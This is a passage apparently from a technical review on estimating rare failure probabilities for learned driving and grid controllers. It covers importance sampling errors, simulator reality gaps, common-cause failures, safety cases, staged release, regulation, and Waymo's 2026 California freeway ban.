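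None of the agent studies described here goes this far. Zhou and colleagues came closest, running 1,000 cascades with the agent acting while each was in progress. They favoured starting outages that are common in historical records, such as several lines that meet at one substation. But they used ordinary random runs, and they compared the severity of cascades with and without the agent, not the yearly frequency of blackouts.

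### People still run the control room

Marchesini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human operators still changed the grid's layout manually, based on past practice. Software acts without approval in narrower roles, such as RTE's automatic zone controllers, but those aren't learned. Liu and Tian's controller, one of the most recent learned ones, has run only in simulation.

Tjhay and colleagues describe a learned agent that acts as an adviser. A dispatcher watches the grid, and the agent recommends an action along with its predicted effect and a level of confidence. The dispatcher can accept the advice, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative.

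The failure rate of an agent that advises a dispatcher also depends on the dispatcher. Suppose the agent gives harmful advice in 1 emergency out of 100, and dispatchers reject 90% of the harmful advice and 20% of the good advice. Dispatchers then act on harmful advice in 1 emergency out of 1,000, but they lose about a fifth of the agent's benefit. If they come to trust the agent and stop checking its advice, both figures change without any change to the software. Simulations without a dispatcher can't measure either figure.

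## How estimates of rare failures go wrong, and how to check them

An evaluator can report a failure probability of one in 10 million with a reported error of 10% and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The 10% covers only random sampling error. It leaves out mistakes in the proposal distribution, the operating distribution, the simulator and the assumptions about which failures are independent. More runs do little or nothing to correct these mistakes, but they narrow the error bars, so a wrong estimate looks more and more precise.

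### Missed failure regions

As in the earlier example, suppose a gust of wind follows a standard normal distribution and the controller fails when the gust is 4 or more. This time it also fails when the gust is −3.6 or less, which is a strong gust from the other side. The true failure probability is about 0.00019, and five-sixths of it comes from the negative side. An evaluator who knows only about the positive failures centres the proposal at 4 and does 450 runs. The estimate is about 0.00003, with a calculated error of 10%.

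The estimator is still unbiased. This proposal has about a 1.5 in 100 trillion chance of drawing −3.6 or less, but any such draw would have a weight of at least 5 billion. Averaged over enough tests, these weights supply the missing 0.00016. They won't appear in any test anyone actually runs, so the error bars don't reflect the missing probability.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. The controller fails at γ or more and at −kγ or less, where k is between 0 and 3, and the evaluator centres the proposal at γ. In the wind example, γ is 4 and k is 0.9. The number of runs a test needs depends on the relative variance, which is the variance of one weighted result divided by the square of the failure probability. As γ increases, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially,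 the estimate settles near the probability of failures at γ or more alone, and the relative variance calculated from the sample stays small. A longer version of the paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), shows that this sample relative variance grows only about as fast as γ.

In the wind example, the evaluator would calculate a relative variance of about 4.5, but the true figure is about 160 trillion. Reducing the actual error to 10% would take 16 quadrillion runs with this proposal, compared with about 520,000 runs of ordinary testing.

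The size of the error depends on how likely the missed failures are. If the negative failures began at −6, they would add only one in a billion to the failure probability, and the estimate would be almost exactly right. When k is below 1, the evaluator has missed the more likely failure region.

Arief and colleagues also tested a two-variable problem with two places where failure was most likely. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the error it calculated was mostly below 5%. Estimates from a splitting method were 30% to 40% too low, so the problem isn't limited to importance sampling.

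### An upper bound from a learned boundary

An evaluator who knew about both regions could draw half the gusts from a curve centred at 4 and half from one centred at −3.6. Reaching a 10% error would then take about 630 runs. More generally, the proposal needs a bell curve centred at the most likely failure in each region. Arief and colleagues call these failures dominating points. With a complicated controller, nobody can be sure of having found them all, so they calculate an upper bound on the failure probability instead.

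The method assumes that making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. Suppose a car avoids a crash when the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the car's own brakes respond 0.3 seconds late. The assumption then implies that the car is also safe with any gentler braking by the vehicle ahead and any shorter delay. On a graph of the two variables, these milder scenarios fill a rectangle with one corner at zero. Every scenario inside at least one safe run's rectangle is certain to be safe if the assumption holds, and the evaluator treats all other scenarios as failures.

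The edge of the combined area is jagged, and each corner may need its own bell curve, which makes the sampling inefficient. So Arief and colleagues train a neural network on the same runs to draw a smoother boundary, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles. An optimiser finds all the dominating points of the region outside this boundary, and importance sampling estimates that region's probability. Because the region contains every true failure, its probability is an upper bound on the true failure probability. The bound is still valid when the starting data are poor, but it is looser.

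In the two-variable problem, the bounds contained the true value even when it was about 4 in 10²⁴. They did so even though the starting data came from the single bell curve that had missed half the probability. The rectangles alone gave an upper bound as much as 100 times looser.

A second test simulated a car following another vehicle for a minute while the leader changed its acceleration at random every four seconds. Arief and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 runs, taking less than seven minutes, could check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimate that ordinary testing would take 3.7 months. But ordinary testing had produced no crashes, so they could not independently confirm that the bounds contained the true rate.

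The assumption about extremes is reasonable for a lead car that brakes harder, but it fails in many scenarios. A pedestrian who steps out two seconds later may be safer, because the car has already passed. On a power grid, high demand can cause a voltage collapse, and low demand can cause an overvoltage. If the assumption is wrong, the upper bound can be too low without any sign of the error in the calculation.

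Ordinary runs are a cruder check that doesn't need the assumption. In the wind example, 50,000 of them would produce about ten failures, whereas the faulty estimate predicts one or two. The evaluator should use the exact binomial interval for such small counts. Bai and Lam found that Wilson's interval, a popular alternative, doesn't always reach its stated confidence level either. An evaluator who keeps running until a set number of failures occurs needs a different version of the exact interval. For failure rates near one in a billion, though, ordinary runs are too slow to be much use.

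### The wrong operating distribution

Suppose the controller fails only when a disturbance reaches 5. If we assume the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, we estimate a failure probability of 2.9 in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the true probability is 27 in 10 million, almost ten times higher. The same mistake matters much less for common failures. With a threshold of 2, the true probability would be only about 50% higher than the estimate.

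Only measurements of real disturbances can show that the spread is 1.1. More simulation can't reveal the mistake, because every simulated disturbance comes from the assumed distribution.

About 200 independent measurements would determine the standard deviation of the disturbances to within 10%, at 95% confidence, but the failure probability could still be anywhere from 1.4 in 100 million to 2.7 in a million, a 200-fold range. With 19,000 measurements, the failure probability would be accurate to within about 30%, provided that the disturbances follow a bell curve.

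Driving behaviour often doesn't. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation of its own error. They then divided each actual error by the predicted standard deviation. On average across their datasets, results beyond 5 were about 71,000 times more common than a bell curve implies. They propose a formula with a heavier tail:

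P(|error| > s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

Here s is measured in predicted standard deviations, a sets the scale, and k is a negative number that sets how heavy the tail is.

Part of the 71,000-fold gap arises because the bell curve is too narrow, rather than because it has the wrong shape. For data from Waymo cars, the fitted values a = 4.1 and k = −0.23 imply a true spread about twice what the network predicted. A bell curve with that wider spread would put 1.6% of errors beyond 5, compared with 3.1% under the formula. The shape matters far more beyond 10, where even the wider bell curve is too low by a factor of about 3,000.

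Standard methods for measuring uncertainty can also fail when the data lack extreme values. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies the chance that a sum of random quantities exceeds a high limit. When the quantities have light tails, the sum usually exceeds the limit because many of them are somewhat high, whereas with heavy tails the cause is usually one enormous value. If the data contain no value that large, a simulation that draws only from the data misses nearly all of the probability in the heavy-tailed case.

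Evaluators often get error bars from the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and measures how much the estimate varies. Suppose an enormous value occurs on average once in 1,000 observations and the evaluator has 100. There is about a 90% chance that the data don't include it, in which case no resample will either. Huang and colleagues found that the bootstrap greatly understated the uncertainty for heavy tails. Fitting the tail with extreme value theory helped, but sometimes introduced a new bias. The fitted tail shape was a useful warning that the evaluator needed more data.

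Another approach is to fit the simulated traffic to real crash statistics. For the Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues scale the probability of each type of human error until each type of crash occurs at its real rate. They assume that crashes rise in proportion to the errors that cause them, but a crash that needs two independent errors becomes four times as common when both errors become twice as common. They repeat the adjustment, which should reduce this problem. After the fitting, however, agreement with the crash statistics is no longer independent evidence that the simulator is right.

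### The wrong simulator

A single simulator can both miss real failures and produce false ones. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small robot car around indoor tracks and repeated the tests in a simulated copy. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. They counted a collision or leaving the lane as a failure.

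| Controller and track | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-based, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based, same track | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With so few failures, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur about 8% of the time even if the lidar-based controller were equally likely to fail on the real track and in simulation. The 5-to-0 split is much harder to attribute to luck. When the researchers gave the lidar-based controller the true positions of the obstacles, it no longer failed on the real track, so the simulation had not reproduced its perception errors. The simulated turning radius was also 45% too small to the left and 14% too small to the right.

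*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar comparison with a full-size car running Baidu's Apollo software. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of a right turn in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which they classed as unsafe. They then repeated seven versions on a test track with a dummy. Two of these had been unsafe in simulation, and 5 of their 8 track runs were unsafe, including one collision. The other five had been safe in simulation, and all but one of their 15 track runs were safe. In that run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

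Even one unsafe track run in 15 among the versions that were safe in simulation matters a great deal, because those versions made up 98% of the total. If the track proportions held for all the versions, about 7.8% of real runs would be unsafe, nearly four times the simulated rate. More than 80% of those unsafe runs would come from versions that had been safe in simulation. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the researchers deliberately tested some versions close to the danger zone. But the exact 95% confidence interval for 1 in 15 is 0.2% to 32%, so the track runs are too few to show that the problem is small.

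Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a formal test of whether real and simulated failure rates agree. In their invented example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). The evaluator wants 95% confidence that the gap is below 2 percentage points. The data support only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses and just passes.

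Such a test is very weak for disasters. If neither the 500 road scenarios nor the simulation contains a crash, the two rates agree, even if the simulator cannot produce one. By the rule of three, the real crash rate could still be 0.6%, or 6,000 times a target of one in a million. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the comparison with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics. They also point out that the rates can be equal even when the failures are different.

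Many validation studies report only one kind of evidence. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. More realistic camera images don't necessarily make a simulated crash rate more accurate. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) likewise said that a simulator good enough for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that five practitioners at one carmaker rated the question of how to validate simulators 4.2 out of 5 for importance.

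The investigators' steady-state models of the Iberian blackout missed most of the voltage rise. The dynamic model, which used an invented grid, came close to the real timing only after ten changes to make it resemble Spain's grid. Grid operators can test dynamic models more often on ordinary disturbances, such as the loss of one power station, by comparing simulated voltages and frequencies with the recorded ones. However, small disturbances don't trip overvoltage relays, so a model with the wrong relay settings could match many of these recordings and still miss the cascade.

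### Failures with a common cause

Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and each misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion encounters. Now suppose that one encounter in 10,000 happens in a dust storm, where each sensor has a 50% chance of missing the obstacle. The chance that all three miss it in a storm is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Storms therefore add

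1/10,000 × 1/8 = 1/80,000

to the probability of a triple miss, which makes it about 12,500 times higher than the independent estimate.

Testing the sensors separately would barely reveal this, because the storms raise each sensor's miss rate only from 0.1% to about 0.105%. Better sensors might not help either. If engineers made each sensor ten times more reliable in clear air, the estimate that assumes independent failures would fall to one in a trillion, but the true rate would stay at about one in 80,000.

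Double misses are a better warning sign because they are common enough to count. If the sensors missed independently, the expected number of double misses in a million encounters would be one for any given pair. The storms would raise it to about 26. But only about 100 of those encounters would be in a storm, possibly all on the same afternoon, so in a record from a year without a storm, the misses would look independent.

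An evaluator can correct for this by including the common cause in the scenario. For storms, the evaluator estimates how often they occur, tests all the sensors together in a storm, and adds the result to the estimate for clear air. This works only for causes that someone has thought of. Before the San Francisco outage, an evaluator could easily have treated requests for remote help from different cars as independent. A claim of one in a billion therefore requires evidence that every event that could defeat all the safeguards at once is at least that rare.

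### Fixing failures and reusing the search

In the wind example, suppose developers fix the failures at 4 and above, and the evaluator repeats the test with the proposal still centred at 4. No run fails, so the estimated failure probability and its calculated error are both zero, but the true probability has fallen only from 0.00019 to 0.00016.

Reusing an adversarial search is misleading in the same way. The driving controller, for example, improved more on the scenes used to retrain it than on new ones.

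Zhao and colleagues model how much risk remains after testing and repair. Suppose a controller has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a random scenario, and developers remove it completely as soon as a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)^t

If each targeted test instead has a probability d of revealing the fault, the result is q(1 − d)^t. Targeted testing is therefore better only if d is greater than q, but d may not be greater.

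For example, an evaluator divides driving into 100 categories and runs ten tests in each. A fault affects 1% of scenarios in a single category. The ten tests in that category have a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the category makes up 20% of real driving, 1,000 tests sampled at random from real driving would have only a 14% chance of missing it. If the category makes up 0.1% of driving, that chance rises to 99%, and the evenly spread tests are better.

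The number of faults fixed is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred such faults would reduce the failure rate less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. The model's assumption that repairs never create new faults is also optimistic.

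Evaluators can keep a second search, with different scenarios and a different objective, hidden from the developers. It loses its independence once developers start fixing the failures it finds, so evaluators eventually have to replace it.

### A checklist

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several proposals and random seeds | Estimates differ by more than their error bars | A failure region that every proposal misses |
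| Weight diagnostics | A few runs supply most of the estimate | Large weights that never appeared |
| A second simulator | The failure rates or types of failure differ | Errors that both simulators share |
| Planted faults | The search fails to find some of them | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Known disasters withheld | The generator or search can't produce anything similar | Disasters unlike any on record |
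| Results as ranges over assumptions | A plausible change moves the result past the acceptable limit | Assumptions that nobody varied |

Changing the random seed is the easiest of these checks and one of the weakest. In the pendulum test described earlier, all ten trials of the cross-entropy method gave about half the true value, so their close agreement was misleading. The runs have to use different proposals, for example by starting from different known failures or using a different margin.

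For weights, a useful diagnostic is the effective number of failures,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

calculated over the runs that failed. A hundred failures with equal weights count as 100. If one of them has 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, they count as only about 1.2. The average weight over all runs, safe ones included, should also be close to 1. In the wind example it would typically be about 0.1, because the proposal almost never draws an ordinary gust. That is a reason to look elsewhere for failures, but it doesn't prove that any exist. The same proposal would give the same low average if the controller failed only at 4 and above, where it works very well.

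A second simulator helps most when different people built it from different data. Two simulators that use the same model of human drivers will probably agree about traffic even if the model is wrong. When two simulators disagree, the evaluator has to find out which is closer to reality, and a good way to start is to run a few track tests of the disputed scenarios.

If engineers plant 20 faults and a search finds all of them, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the search would find at least 86% of faults of the same kind. But engineers tend to plant faults they can imagine, and those may be easier to find than faults they overlooked.

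An evaluator can often test a range of assumptions without new runs. With importance sampling, the evaluator can reweight existing runs for a different operating distribution, as long as the proposal distribution covers the scenarios that matter under it. In the sensor example, if storms could affect anywhere from one encounter in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the evaluator should report the triple-miss rate as a range from one in 800,000 to one in 8,000.

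Varying the assumptions also shows which ones need better data. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a model that lacked suitable data for some values, which were varied over plausible ranges. The time a car took to notice a hazard it had first overlooked had almost no effect on safety compared with how often its driving decisions failed. An evaluator using that model would do better to collect data on how often decisions fail.

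## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

An evaluator may by now have a safe driving record, some replayed crashes, a list of failures from a search and a range for the failure probability. Someone must still decide whether this evidence justifies releasing the controller. The usual way to set out that decision is a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for market. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and links each one to its evidence, assumptions and remaining doubts.

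### A safety case for a robotaxi fleet

Suppose a company wants to install new software in 1,000 robotaxis in one city. It claims that, when there is no ice or snow, the fleet will have fewer than five serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles. It also claims that the cars won't block the streets in a citywide emergency.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions met the crash limit | Three serious-injury crashes in 200 million driverless miles | The new version drove none of those miles |
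| The new version is as safe in familiar situations | Replays of recorded drives and past crashes | The update may have added a fault elsewhere |
| Rare traffic dangers don't push the rate over the limit | A search for failures, then importance sampling | The search may have missed a failure region |
| The simulator is accurate enough | Track tests and comparisons with road data | Too few tests to reveal rare disagreements |
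| The cars recognise ice and snow and stop safely | Track tests and simulated changes in the weather | Ice may form during a trip |
| The fleet copes with a citywide emergency | A reconstructed power outage and drills with remote staff | Very few real emergencies to compare with |

The weakest part of the crash argument is the simulator's accuracy, because the replays and the importance sampling both depend on it. The emergency claim is weaker still, because even a fleet that had handled three large outages without trouble could have a 63% chance of blocking the streets in the next one.

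The doubts about the separate claims also add up. If the company has 95% confidence in each of the five claims about crashes, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole argument, the company would need 99% confidence in each claim. At 99% confidence, the driving record's upper limit rises from 3.9 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles to 5.02, just over the maximum the company set.

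A company that writes its own safety case can choose evidence that suits it. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, describes a Bayesian risk estimate in which a lack of evidence counts against release. This removes the temptation to leave gaps in the evidence, although Kodiak's engineers still choose the assumptions.

A safety case for a learned grid controller would have a similar structure, but the operating record at the top of the table would be almost empty. Much more of the argument would depend on simulation, including a dynamic model that few operators can check against a real collapse.

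### Making the claim easier to prove

The simplest way to strengthen a safety case is to narrow what it claims. A company without good evidence about freeways can keep its cars off them. It then has to show that the cars stay off. Such a restriction can fail, as it did when a routing error put a Waymo on Route 101.

Another option is to add a simple backup controller. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes pairing a "doer", which may be a learned controller that nobody fully trusts, with a "checker" that engineers build and verify by conventional methods. The checker uses a cautious definition of safe behaviour and triggers a safe response when the doer goes outside it. On a grid, for example, it could block any switching action that would load a line above 90% of its limit. Responsibility for safety then rests entirely on the checker, which is much easier to analyse than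 a neural network.

Suppose the doer proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 10 million hours. But suppose half of the dangerous proposals occur in dense fog, which blinds a camera that both controllers use, and the checker misses half of those. A dangerous action then gets through about once in 40,000 hours, or 250 times as often. Testing the checker only in clear weather would not reveal this, so evaluators have to test it in the conditions that make the doer fail. Koopman also notes that perception is especially hard to assure, and a checker can't protect a pedestrian whom neither controller has detected.

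Spain's automatic defences were a backup that didn't suit the failure, since disconnecting customers could push the voltage even higher.

Remote assistants are another backup, and Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxis can't yet operate safely in general use without them. For this to work, the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have the time and means to act, and make the right decision. The car may not request help, because learned software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Koopman also wants companies to plan for a surge of requests after an outage, hurricane or earthquake. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman's point that a 98% success rate isn't so great across 1,000 cars, since it would leave 20 of them in trouble at the same time.

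An operator can also limit what the controller may do. A grid controller that can change output by at most 100 megawatts can't use up continental Europe's 3-gigawatt fast reserve by itself. But 40 copies acting on the same bad data could remove 4 gigawatts, so the limit has to cover their combined effect. The checker would have to block even small changes that could overload a local line and start a cascade.

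### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits the harm a bad controller can do while evidence accumulates. A fleet the size of Waymo's drives about 3.8 million miles a week. Suppose an update has a hidden fault that causes one serious crash per million miles, and engineers need two weeks after the first crash to find the fault and withdraw the update. The expected number of further crashes in those two weeks is about eight if every car has the update, and 0.15 if only 2% of the cars have it.

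The small stage also produces evidence slowly. At that size, the first crash would come after 13 weeks on average, and a four-week stage would have a 74% chance of ending without one. The company might then install the faulty update in every car. Near misses can give an earlier warning, but only of faults that produce them.

The rule of three shows how cautiously to expand. If n miles have passed without a serious crash and the next stage covers m miles, the expected number of crashes at the 95% upper limit is

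3m/n

A stage as long as all the driving so far could therefore result in three crashes, and one ten times as long could result in 30. These figures are pessimistic, but the company can't rule them out without other evidence.

Small stages are least informative about failures with a common cause. In the earlier calculation of requests for remote help during an outage, a queue formed only in fleets of more than 800 cars, so a company that had expanded from 50 cars to 500 would have seen no sign of the problem. The company could have found it by sending its remote centre simulated requests from 1,000 cars before putting that many on the road.

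Under its small-series scheme, the European Commission allows at most 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle, a cap that acts as a stage in a gradual rollout. If each car ran for 4,000 hours a year, the first 1,500 would cover 6 million hours a year. At the EU's indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours, they would cause 0.6 deaths a year on average, while a type ten times as dangerous would cause six. By the rule of three, showing that a type met the limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or five years for those 1,500 cars. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, where speeds are low.

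### Whether to trust a probability bound

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for a proven upper bound on the failure probability. Proving that a car is safe in every possible scenario is too hard, they say, and ordinary simulation can badly underestimate the risk. They would use mathematical proof for the scenarios simple enough to allow it and statistics for the rest. For the statistical part, it is enough to show that

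estimated failure probability + sampling error + vehicle-model error + environment-model error < θ

where θ is the acceptable limit. The vehicle-model error comes from differences between the simulated vehicle and the real one, and the environment-model error from differences between simulated and real surroundings.

He, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the two model errors, which more runs don't reduce, are hard to calculate. The environment-model error can be as large as the total probability of the real scenarios that the simulation leaves out. If those scenarios make up one in 100,000 and the limit is one failure in a million, a controller could pass every simulated test and still fail ten times as often as the limit allows.

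Koopman's 2018 talk uses a numerical example to suggest that simulations leave out a lot. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will include each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the same testing will include only 1% of them. Fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) similarly criticises industry safety standards for emphasising already identified hazards, although driverless cars operate in an open world.

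Measuring the total rate of surprises doesn't require a list of every kind. A billion miles would contain about 1,000 surprises in either of Koopman's cases, enough to measure their combined rate to within about 6%. Koopman's example is therefore a strong objection to finding and fixing failures one at a time and to simulators built from past surprises, but a much weaker objection to a bound based on real driving, though the driving would take a long time.

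The record can also help to distinguish the two cases. Under a standard estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of surprises so far whose kind has occurred exactly once. After a billion miles, the estimate would be close to zero if there were 100 kinds, because almost none would have occurred only once, and about 99% if there were 100,000. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide surprises into kinds, and it doesn't help with an earthquake that the fleet hasn't yet experienced.

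Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is some evidence that unfamiliar situations can be managed. Koopman responds that current robotaxis combine computer and human control, because remote assistants deal with many of these situations. He thinks that handling enough of them to accept the remaining risk is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

Another problem with mathematical proofs is that fine-tuning a network changes its weights and makes any earlier proof or validation obsolete, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. They don't expect formal proofs for complex driving systems at this stage.

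In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman also objects to relying on a single number. Koopman imagines automated cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child hit at a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would call that safe. Koopman wants companies to meet several requirements at once, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. Regulators could set a separate probability bound for each group, but each bound would take more miles to prove because crashes involving any one group are rarer than crashes overall.

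A bound stated with its assumptions is still useful because it shows how much risk the known scenarios contribute. Track tests might be enough to check the model errors when the limit is one failure in 1,000, but they aren't enough when it is one in a billion. He, Feng and colleagues leave practical ways of measuring those errors to future research.

### What industry testers do

Researchers have published far more about finding failures than about deciding when to stop looking. Song and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker. Four of them proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated the questions for importance. Two questions about end-to-end systems tied for first. In these systems, a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions without the usual separate stages. One question was how this design changes the way cars should be tested, and the other was how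 to argue that the testing is complete. From 1,389 papers, the researchers selected 17 that addressed these questions, of which 16 were about generating dangerous scenarios and one was about completeness.

The practitioners said they already used methods similar to subset simulation, a form of splitting, but struggled with the number of variables. They valued tests built around the hardest situations a car can still handle, because differences between software versions are clearest there. But many of their scenarios were recordings they couldn't freely alter, and some published methods needed too many tools to fit into their existing systems. They also doubted that tiny changes to individual pixels matched anything a real camera would record. Changes to a pedestrian's clothing seemed more relevant to them, since they had seen cases where the colour of the clothing made a pedestrian blend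 into the background.

They gave low priority to a method that searches for deadlocks, where several automated cars block one another, because they considered collisions more critical. That is reasonable for a company without a large driverless fleet, and they expected deadlocks to matter more at scale. The San Francisco outage is a good reason for a robotaxi operator to rank deadlocks higher.

The practitioners still had no agreed way to measure how much of the scenario space they had covered, set a coverage target, or relate coverage to safety. This is one company's experience, but the same gap would weaken any safety case that treats a long search as evidence that few failures remain.

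### What regulators require

The UN's rules for automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, make the safety case central to approval. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, explains that manufacturers must support the safety case with simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single method is enough. According to UN News, they must also have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, record safety-relevant data, and monitor and report on performance after release. A report in GlobalAutoRegs notes that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a technology whose failures are hard to list in advance, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

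The reviewer needs to know where a simulator stops being reliable. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and identify its limitations.

The European Union's rules for automated valet parking specify a fixed set of test scenarios. In one, an object the size of the smallest road user the car can detect sits behind a curve on a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass-or-fail criteria and can require extra scenarios.

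The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply. The duties for such systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). In North America, the extreme-weather standard TPL-008-1 requires planners to test their grids, but it isn't an approval test for a learned controller, and a grid that passes with today's operators could still fail with different software in control.

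### California's freeway ban

Evidence from the road can also reverse a decision to deploy. On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones in California. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into construction zones on highways. On 5 November, three cars entered the same closure on Route 101. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo from freeways from 11 November.

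Waymo told Newsweek that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It still paused freeway driving elsewhere to evaluate its performance. The company had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time that year that its freeway rides in California had been halted (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

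The Route 101 incidents would have left Waymo's crash rate unchanged. The DMV acted because a known failure had recurred after corrective measures, which undermined any claim that those measures had worked. Its ban kept the cars out of the situation in which they had failed and left the rest of the service running. The ban may send passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often on the streets where Waymo has been compared with them. That could count against the ban, but the comparison leaves out freeways, and people work on foot inside these closures.

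The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. By the rule of three, showing that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. At 20 closures a night, test cars with human drivers ready to take over would need 150 nights. Simulation could reduce the number of nights if the simulated cones, signs and lights were close enough to real ones. More training might not solve the problem. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

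By the end of November, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Until a fix is ready, a company can reduce the risk by taking the affected cars off the road or keeping them out of the conditions in which they fail.
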